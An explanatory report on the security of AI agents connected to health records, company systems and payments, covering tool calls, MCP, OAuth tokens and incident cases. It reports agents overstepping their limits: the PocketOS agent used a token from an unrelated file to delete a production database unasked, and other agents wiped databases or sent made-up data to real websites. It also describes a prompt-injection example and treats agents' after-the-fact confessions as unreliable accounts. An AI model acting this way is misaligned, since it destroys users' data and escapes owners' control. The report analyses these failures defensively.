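# Connecting generative AI to health records, business processes and commerce: the safety questions

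## What does it mean to connect a language model to records, company systems and payments?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. With a chatbot, a person types a question, the model writes an answer, and the person takes any action that follows. Since the end of 2024, companies have increasingly let the software take those actions too. They connect models to inboxes, patient records, customer databases and payment services, where the model can look things up and make changes itself. A connected model's mistakes can therefore do damage without a person acting on them, for example when it sends a wrong message or payment.

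A connected language model is usually called an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes models that act for a person by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. This report uses "agent" in that sense, to mean a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can choose and carry out actions as well as write text. A tool is ordinary software ("search the inbox", "book a slot") with a written description of what it does and which inputs it needs.

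### One request, from words to action

Suppose a patient types "move my appointment to next week and pay the fee" into an assistant on her clinic's website. The technology in this invented example is typical.

The program that runs the model, which engineers call the host, adds her sentence to the model's context, all the text the model uses to produce its next words. The context already holds the clinic's standing instructions and descriptions of the tools for finding appointments, listing free slots, rescheduling and charging a card. From this text the model produces a plan that no programmer at the clinic wrote down. The plan might be to look up the existing appointment, find a free slot, move the booking, check the fee and pay it.

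The model then writes a tool call. A tool call is a structured request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, send, buy or delete something. The one that moves the booking might look like this:

`{"tool": "reschedule_appointment", "appointment": "A-1182", "new_time": "Thursday 09:30"}`

At this point the tool call is still only text. The model has no direct connection to the clinic's computers; the host recognises the format and sends the call. Before it is sent, it can pass through an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 89 sources, builds its whole analysis around this moment, because the user's identity, her intention, the permissions and the organisation's rules must all be consistent with one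 another here. However, nothing forces a host to have such a check.

The clinic's system restricts who can make requests, so the host attaches an access token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a system within stated limits. These limits, called the token's scope, are the operations and data that the token permits. A sensible scope here would cover this patient's appointments but not her test results. The system accepts any request within the scope of a valid token, whatever led the model to make it.

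The model connects to the electronic health record, the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient, with diagnoses, medicines, test results and bookings. Programs usually reach it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for exchanging electronic health records. FHIR divides the record into typed pieces, such as an appointment, a prescription or a lab result, which a program can request or update one at a time. The payment service has a different interface and requires a different token.

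The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard by which agents find and call outside tools and data sources. It removes much of the work of building a custom connector between each assistant and each service; few of these connections would exist if every one had to be custom-built. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, a small program that lists the available tools and passes the agents' calls to the service. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, notes that MCP's initial design had no authentication. He also points out that a second login is easy to overlook. After the agent logs in to the MCP server, the server must log in to the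 system behind it, and in late 2025 developers often improvised that step.

In the clinic example, the record system returns a confirmed appointment for Thursday at 09:30, with a fee of 25 dollars. The host adds this result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes a payment call, the payment service returns a receipt, and the model writes a message to the patient that everything is done. The loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

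The patient wrote one sentence, and the agent made four or five calls that she didn't see. This is quite normal. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), a request for help preparing for a meeting leads to calls to a calendar, a chat service, an inbox and a document store. Everything those systems return, including whatever a stranger once typed into a notes field, becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

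### Reading, writing and taking it back

A read fetches information without changing the outside system, while a write changes something, for example by moving a booking, sending a message or charging a card. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools in much the same way, into perception tools that fetch data, reasoning tools that analyse it and action tools that modify something outside. An agent without action tools cannot move a user's money, though it can still mislead her.

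Some writes are easier to undo than others. A clinic can move a rescheduled appointment back if nobody has taken the old slot. A merchant can refund a card payment, with some trouble. A cryptocurrency transfer is much harder to recover, and nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside its own closed domain. The "safe to repeat" label matters when, for example, the connection drops halfway through a payment. The host may not know whether the charge went through, and if the tool is not safe to repeat, a second attempt can bill the patient twice. By default, a tool without labels counts as one that writes, may be destructive, is not safe to repeat and reaches outside its domain. But the labels are only hints (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). Many servers ship without them,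 and a dishonest operator can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Guarantees have to come from network controls or from isolating the software.

Reading can also do harm, because a disclosure can't be undone once a diagnosis has reached the wrong person. Reading is also how outside text gets into the model's context. The same blog gives the example of a tool that searches emails, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has in that session. Searching is riskier when the agent also has a tool that can post to the open web than when it only summarises the results for the owner of the inbox.

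Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its interface for developers and classed only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they come from one company's data from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude, the company's own model, did the classifying. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones or see what safeguards its customers had added later in the process.

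### How many connections there are

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, has made the most careful count of agent tools so far. Surapani and colleagues, in their September 2026 review, cite the total as 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025 there were about 4,900. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a public registry for MCP servers, began with 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after checking.

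Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. The number of servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures are good evidence of what developers are building and trying out, but weaker evidence of what agents do in practice. A download is an installation, and nobody knows how many calls follow it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Two thirds of the tools are for software development. Health care has no separate category and is grouped with logistics, public safety and several other fields in a remainder of about 5%. The data also exclude private tools, and a hospital or bank is unlikely to publish its internal connections on GitHub.

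Newer figures show steep growth, though they come from people with a stake in the protocol. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by MCP's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of the MCP developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. It does not give the January number, so the multiple could reflect a very large increase in calls or just a very low starting point.

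### Four routes to harm

Harm from a connected model can come about in four ways. The examples are all invented.

The agent may disclose data to the wrong person. For example, a small firm might connect an assistant to its shared drive, and a part-time employee might ask it how much holiday she gets. The assistant answers correctly but adds a comparison with a colleague, taken from a spreadsheet that also explains his three months of sick leave. It can do this because its account has access to the spreadsheet, even though the employee does not.

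An agent may also take a wrong action by mistake, even when there is no attacker and no one exceeds their permissions. For example, a man with a physiotherapy session and a scan on Thursday tells an agent to cancel "Thursday's appointment", and it cancels the scan, which he has waited four months for.

Text written by someone else may steer an agent that can read email and make payments. For example, a woman asks her agent to go through her inbox and pay the bills that are due. One email contains a line, in white letters on a white background, saying that the electricity company has a new account number. The agent sends the payment to that account. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user.

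Finally, an error may spread from one system to the next, even if every system after the first works correctly on what it receives. For example, an agent summarises a consultation and writes that the patient is allergic to penicillin, when the doctor's note said that her father is. A second program copies the allergy into her record, the pharmacy's software blocks a prescription because of it, and the next doctor finds three sources that agree.

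Real cases will often combine these routes, and an agent under a stranger's influence will usually end up disclosing or paying something. The routes are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A narrower scope would have prevented access to the sick-leave spreadsheet, but it would not have stopped the scan from being cancelled, because the man had given permission to cancel appointments.

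Stein puts misbehaviour by a model that pursues some aim of its own in the same category as plain error. In both cases the tendency comes from the model, but its tools determine whether anything happens and how far it can go. For questions of access that grouping seems right, even if the causes have little in common, so such misbehaviour doesn't seem to need a fifth route.

### Why ordinary software controls fit badly

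Computer security has long used the principle of least privilege to limit overpowered programs. Under this principle, a program or person holds only the permissions the present task needs. This works reasonably well on a phone because a developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and declares which permissions it requires, and an expert can read the code to check whether it needs them.

Christodorescu and colleagues show why an agent's permissions are hard to set in advance. In their example, a programmer tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code and task lists, saying that the work is finished. The agent needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else. But nobody could know this until the programmer typed the request, and there is no app whose code an expert could have read beforehand. If the programmer then asks for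 a summary of the same issue, the agent should read it but has no reason to write. If the issue turns out to depend on another one, a good assistant would probably read that too, so the task would grow because of text the agent found along the way. Wiping the context and working out new permissions for each request would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned so far.

The same prompt can also produce different text on different runs, so an agent that passes a test may still fail the same task next time. This is a problem if the model itself has to block forbidden actions. If it correctly refuses a forbidden action 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a component.

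The instructions an agent receives are less clear than those given to older software. A click on a "Pay 25 dollars" button clearly records what the person agreed to. As South observes, an agent may instead have to work out what it is authorized to do from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment. The instruction "Pay the fee" leaves out which fee to pay and the maximum amount. The model fills in these details, so the payment service receives a precise order that the patient never gave in that form. In an ordinary web shop, the person who wants the purchase also chooses the action. With an agent, the user makes a request, the model chooses the action, the host holds the credential and a fourth party carries out the order, so a valid token does not prove that the action matched what the user wanted.

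The older controls are still useful. South finds that existing login and permission standards work well when an agent operates inside one organisation with its user present. They begin to fall short when the agent crosses between organisations, works alone for long periods or serves several people with different permissions. Surapani and colleagues likewise claim no new principle; the hard part is applying the old ones at every tool call. At the invented clinic, an enforcement point could refuse any charge above the fee listed for that appointment, no matter what the model wrote, but it would need the patient to confirm that she was free on Thursday at 09:30.

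## What has gone wrong when agents worked inside company systems?

Companies and developers have reported several cases where an agent with valid access destroyed something nobody wanted destroyed, with no attacker involved. The most detailed report comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software manages reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

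On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran inside Cursor, a program for writing code, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes.

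The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, according to Crane, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the volume. This erased the production database and the backups that Crane knew about, and took nine seconds by his count.

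On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, though Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

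### What let one request do so much

The damage depended on several conditions, and a change to any of them would have prevented it or made it smaller.

The token gave much broader access than its purpose required. Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be narrowed at all, but Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace and one project, plus a separate system in which users grant outside apps specific permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, covering the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

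Railway is probably right about which tokens existed, since any customer could check. But Crane's complaint is still partly valid. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab describes no token that can only manage domains. Even a project token for production, where PocketOS presumably had its live domains, might have been able to delete the production volume.

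Railway's API, its interface for software, also deleted volumes at once and without a confirmation step, whereas a person who deleted one through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of 1 May, extends the 48-hour window to the API and gives the PocketOS case as the reason. This delay would not have stopped the agent's request, but Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon.

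The test environment, staging, was not properly separated from production either. The agent's task was in staging, but its token worked in both environments, and a volume ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to.

Crane points to Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website, but that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any of its own. Crane evidently didn't know about these copies, and for more than a day Railway did not tell him that they could help.

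None of this explains why the agent went looking for a token. It had written instructions against destructive actions, both from Cursor and from PocketOS's project rules. Those instructions were part of the model's context, so they could influence what it wrote but could not block a call. Crane draws the same conclusion and wants the token system and the API to enforce the restrictions. A later section discusses how far permissions can be narrowed before an agent stops being useful.

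### Where the accounts differ

PocketOS got its data back, although several later accounts omit or contradict this. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, says Crane told his followers that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and that Cooper confirmed the timing. Those 30 minutes must run from a later contact, because Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and the data came back about two days afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

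The first account of the incident was hard to correct. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the losses but not the recovery. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, wrote on 28 May that some recent data "was permanently lost", a month after both companies had announced that the data had been recovered. The records did have a three-month gap on the Saturday when Crane described it. Most of the evidence indicates that the gap was temporary, though neither company has published a check of the restored records.

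Accounts also differ on the agent's task. Crane mentions only "a routine task" in staging. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Deleting the wrong thing after being told to clean up would be a much more ordinary mistake than deleting unasked. But Crane's post doesn't mention such a command, and Business Today names no other source for it. Crane's version is better supported, though he does not quote the prompt.

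The account therefore comes largely from the founder, Crane. Railway confirms the request, the token and the deleted volume, all of which it could see. It could not see the session in Cursor, so the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the agent's instructions all come from Crane, who was angry and had already contacted lawyers. Railway had its own interests too, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes the company's MCP server, claiming that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, since an agent can still choose the wrong tool from a fixed list.

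### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had done this and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Much of the press coverage quoted this answer at length.

When Crane typed his question, the host ran the model again on the text of the session, which now included the rules, the deletion and the question from Crane, who had just lost his database. The model produced an answer that fitted that text. Another copy of the model that had taken no part in the events could probably have written much the same confession from the same transcript. The agent was therefore not in the position of a witness, although its confession reads like testimony.

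Some of the agent's explanation can still be checked. Crane found that the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's rules, and the session log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The claim that the agent assumed the deletion would stay within staging can't be checked this way, because it concerns what led the model to write the call. The model may have worked from that assumption, or nothing about environments may have affected the call and the assumption may have first appeared when Crane asked for a reason. Futurism and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* both cautioned readers about the story because some of it came from the chatbot.

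An experiment would give better evidence. An engineer could restore the session to the moment before the deletion, run it a few hundred times connected to fake systems, and count how often the agent deletes the volume. She could then remove the rule against guessing, or the file with the token, and count again. If the agent deleted the volume about as often without the rule, the rule had little effect, regardless of what the agent later wrote about breaking it. Neither Crane nor Railway reports such a test.

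PocketOS apparently already had a rule against guessing, written in capital letters. Anyone who takes the agent's confession at face value will want to respond with a stricter rule, but that may not prevent another failure.

### Other cases, and who confirmed them

An agent's report of what it did is more useful than its theory of why. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 stopped mid-job and told a developer that it had destroyed his database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to his production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

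The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command first empties a "shadow" database, a scratch copy it uses for the comparison. The agent gave it the address of the production database as the shadow. This reset all 22 tables, including the users, their reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because they were missing from the old files the software used to rebuild the structure.

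It was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. The Reddit post is the only evidence that this happened. An enforcement point that checked for words like "delete" or "drop" would have let this command through, because the command's name suggests that it only compares things.

eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* recalls a similar incident from a year earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during an experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored. Both sides therefore agree that the deletion happened, and such agreement between customer and vendor is rare in this field.

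Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", in The Decoder's summary. A system that customers used was down for 13 hours. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the employees who operated them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

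Amazon confirms the December interruption but blames "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured permissions. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters. The newspaper's sources described a second incident as well. Amazon has made two statements about this one without explicitly denying that something happened. It first told the paper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

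Both accounts of the December event may be correct. A role with excessive permissions let the change reach production, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it takes this cause seriously. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and the permissions would have allowed that. But an ordinary script deletes an environment only if a programmer has written that step into it, so if the newspaper's sources are right that the agent chose to delete the environment, that choice was also part of the cause.

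The case with the weakest evidence involves a Swedish television show. In October 2026, the broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

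TV4's explanation changed over time. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first spoke of a technical fault and knew nothing about any AI. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own. Finally, the channel announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private. It is certain that the backup failed and the raw footage survived. On this evidence, the case should not count as damage by an agent, although many headlines treated it that way.

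Anthropic recently published a report on unintended actions by its own models in other organisations' systems. Because the admission goes against the company's interest, it is more credible than an anonymous tip. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to a US police website in July while working through test tasks. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 false and incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. As at PocketOS, work meant as a test reached a real system.

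### Why lists of incidents give no failure rate

Halamish and Tokarev tried to collect such cases systematically. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, AI-safety research, the security press and online discussions among engineers. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out the relevant cases and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 "verified" cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

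The word "verified" is too strong for the study's evidence. Halamish and Tokarev do not define it, and several of their examples are complaints by single users on GitHub. In one, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved about $1,446 worth of currency between two of his own wallets. Another example is a Sears customer-service system whose records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like a storage misconfiguration rather than something an agent did. The study also includes robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers.

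The numbers don't add up either. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, 218 in total, and the study does not explain how this relates to 188 or 344. It counts 22 data exposures in one place and apparently 18 in another. It also missed that PocketOS had recovered its data. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The collection is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but its totals are unreliable.

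Even a perfect list of incidents would not show how often agents fail, because it would not include the total number of deployments. If each of the 188 cases was a separate deployment, the failure rate would be about 1.9% across 10,000 deployments but 0.002% across ten million. The missing total also makes the trend hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. But if companies run many more agents, incidents can increase even while each agent becomes safer. More people may also have started to report them.

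Independent databases don't share the vendor's interest, but they have the other difficulties. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists PocketOS as incident 1469, with three reports, and says the deletion "reportedly" happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also has an entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its AI-written summary records "significant data loss". Both databases depend on what reaches the press, and both were among Cyera's sources, so their agreement with Cyera is not independent confirmation.

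Surveys can give rates among the people who answered. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, received 445 responses from IT and security staff in September and November 2025. Claw Times reports that 53% described agents exceeding their permissions and 8% said this never happened. It also gives a rate of 92%, which counts every answer other than "never" as a violation. Zenity, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

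A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security, appeared in April 2026. According to *AI Agent Incidents* by Kiteworks, which also sells security software, the survey found that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one security incident caused by an AI agent in the past year. The figure is a share of organisations, so a firm with one agent and one failure counts the same as a firm with ten thousand agents and one failure. It suggests that incidents are common among the companies that answered, but a hospital or shop cannot use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail.

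The surveys are more useful for showing what the public lists miss. Data exposure was the most common kind of harm in the April survey, but in Cyera's collection, deletions and destroyed code outnumber exposures by 65 to 22. This is most likely because companies can keep a leak quiet or never notice it, while customers soon notice a missing database. Halamish and Tokarev themselves suspect that exposures are underreported. If so, the deletions that dominate the news are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, as are most of the cases above.

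The companies that run these systems could calculate a failure rate. Railway, for example, could count the deletions that agents request and how many of those its customers reverse within its 48-hour window. It would first have to distinguish agents' requests from those of ordinary scripts, which its API treated the same way in April.

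## How is an agent given authority to act for someone?

When the agent at PocketOS sent Railway a request to delete a volume, it included a valid token, and Railway's software deleted the volume. A valid token shows who is making a request, or at least whose credential they hold. Establishing this is called authentication. Authorization is the separate decision about what that person or program may do. For example, a photo badge shows a receptionist who an employee is, but not whether she may enter the server room.

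South explains that authentication has two parts when an agent acts for a person. The service must identify the software that is calling it. It must also identify the person the software is acting for and verify that she agreed to this. If she gave the agent her password instead, the service could not distinguish the agent from her, and the agent could do everything she can.

### One grant, step by step

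OAuth, the standard behind prompts such as "Allow this app to see your calendar?", lets a user give software limited access without sharing her password. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows one such grant under the current MCP rules. In its example, a user asks a desktop assistant to fetch the board's third-quarter slides from her company's file store, an MCP server the assistant has never contacted.

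The assistant first sends its request without a token. The file store refuses and returns the address of a document that names the authorization server the store trusts, so the assistant can find where to ask for permission. An authorization server is software that asks users for consent and issues tokens. In a company, it is often part of the normal login system.

Next, the assistant identifies itself to the authorization server, for example with the web address of a file that describes it, and opens a browser window. The user logs in there, sees that the assistant is requesting read access to one collection of documents, and approves. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. The exchange also requires a secret that the assistant generated at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

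The assistant now repeats its original request with the token attached. The file store checks that the token is genuine and current, that the authorization server issued it for this file store, and that its scope covers reading these documents. Then it returns the slides.

However, the user consents only once, and Dissanayaka points out that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways she never pictured.

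### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification of 28 July, makes authorization optional, so a server that lets anyone in can still comply with the protocol. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes this version as current in September. The specification's rules cover servers that agents reach over the web. A server that communicates directly with a program on the same computer should instead take its credentials from its local environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file.

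The strictest rules concern where a token can be used. The client, the agent's side of the connection, must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must never pass on a token it receives. If the file store needs data from a separate storage service, it has to obtain its own token. Without these rules, a dishonest server could use an assistant's token somewhere else.

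Most of the rules about scope are recommendations. Clients should request only the scopes they need. If a call exceeds the token's scope, the server should refuse it and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for it.

These rules can still lead to broad tokens in two ways. When a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, this list is meant to be minimal, but each operator writes its own. And when a client asks for an additional scope, it should request all the earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. In a long session, the token can gain scopes with each new kind of task.

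Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of the draft released in May, says the specification still does not cover the agent's identity, authorization of each request, delegation or audit. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, notes that MCP sets no policy for individual tools or their inputs. A company can follow every MCP rule and still have an agent whose token allows "refunds" without limiting which ones.

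### The user's permissions or the agent's own

There are two common ways to give an agent access. Suppose Maria works in customer support at an online shop and sets up an agent to help with complaints. With delegated access, the agent acts with some or all of Maria's permissions. With a service identity, it has an account that belongs to the agent or application, not to Maria or any other user.

With delegated access, the agent can reach at most what Maria can. That may still be far more than handling a complaint requires, since few employees have permissions limited to a single task. A service identity used by the whole department needs enough access for everyone's work, so it usually has more than any one employee has. The assistant in the first section that revealed a colleague's sick leave had this kind of access.

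The audit log, the record of who did what, also differs. If the agent uses Maria's login, the log shows Maria, even for a refund the agent made while she was asleep. South calls this impersonation and wants it replaced with delegation, where the agent can be identified separately from the user. If the agent uses a service identity, the log shows "support-agent", and nobody can tell which of forty employees made the request.

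Surapani and colleagues call this second problem an attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. They argue that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments. But this treats a share of organisations as a share of deployments, and the 72% of organisations that fell short could include a firm that can trace nine of its ten agents.

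When an employee leaves a company, the IT department disables their account, and any agent using access they delegated should stop. This can interrupt work their colleagues depend on. The agent may also not stop immediately, because a token that has already been issued can keep working until it expires or is revoked.

An agent with a service identity conveniently keeps working as before, but there may no longer be anyone responsible for it, and Maria can use its key from home if she kept a copy. Silverlock notes that companies designed service accounts for stable, long-lived software such as payroll systems, and that these accounts often have broad scopes and long-lived keys that are rarely changed.

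Surapani and colleagues recommend that every agent have a registered owner and a list of permitted tools, and that the company review the agent's access when those tools change. South says companies can manage agents through the systems they already use to create and remove employee accounts.

Delegated access seems the better default for an assistant that helps one person while she is present. A nightly job runs with no user present, so it probably needs a service identity. If it uses one, the identity's scope and key deserve more care.

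### The tokens stolen from Drift

A theft in August 2025 showed how much damage standing credentials can do. Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes on sales leads. It held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and at other services those customers had connected.

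An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record's report on the findings of the security firm Mandiant. The intruder also got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. According to Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder exported large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

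Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens also covered hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

There is no sign that the chatbot's model did anything wrong, and Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce. Salesforce returned data because the tokens it received were valid. Much of this activity would have appeared in the logs under Drift's connection, where Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for unusual behaviour.

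Cloudflare was one of the victims. The intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own API tokens, all of which it replaced, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

Shorter token lifetimes would have helped only partly. OAuth often issues a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets an app get new access tokens without asking the user again. The intruder stole refresh tokens too, so the access tokens' expiry offered little protection. And if an export takes three minutes, a thief who acts immediately can finish it before even a ten-minute token expires.

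Another defence ties a token to a private key, so a thief needs both. This would have worked only if Drift had kept the keys where the intruder couldn't reach them. MCP's rule that a token is valid for only one server would not have stopped the Salesforce exports, because the intruder used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, addresses the problem that a log may name either Maria or her agent but not both. The agent presents its existing credentials to the authorization server and receives a new token. The relevant part might look like this:

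`{"sub": "maria", "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}, "scope": "orders:read"}`

The first `sub` (subject) entry identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, and the `act` (actor) entry identifies the program that uses it. If the support agent hands part of the work to a refund agent, another exchange can list the refund agent as the actor and keep the support agent in a nested entry. An investigator can then trace the chain of delegation back to Maria.

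The new token can also have a narrower scope or work at only one service. Silverlock relies on this in Cloudflare's proposal, but notes that the authorization server's policy determines what the server issues. The server could therefore issue a token with the same broad scope as the original.

Each time an agent delegates work, it should pass on only the part of its authority that the sub-agent needs. Suppose Maria asks her agent to resolve a complaint, and the agent delegates summarising the customer's emails to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent inherits permission to make refunds, a mistake or a planted instruction in an email could cost the shop money. If its token only lets it read those emails, the worst result is probably a bad summary. The sub-agent also has less information about what Maria wanted, since it gets only the main agent's short description of the task.

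Surapani and colleagues discuss macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict, for example to "this order only" or "for ten minutes", before passing them on. The recipient cannot remove these restrictions. Newer proposals for agents add a signed record of each handover. The designs are largely similar, but Surapani and colleagues describe this similarity as a shared intuition among a few early sources. A restriction also works only if the service at the end of the chain can interpret it.

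### The confused deputy

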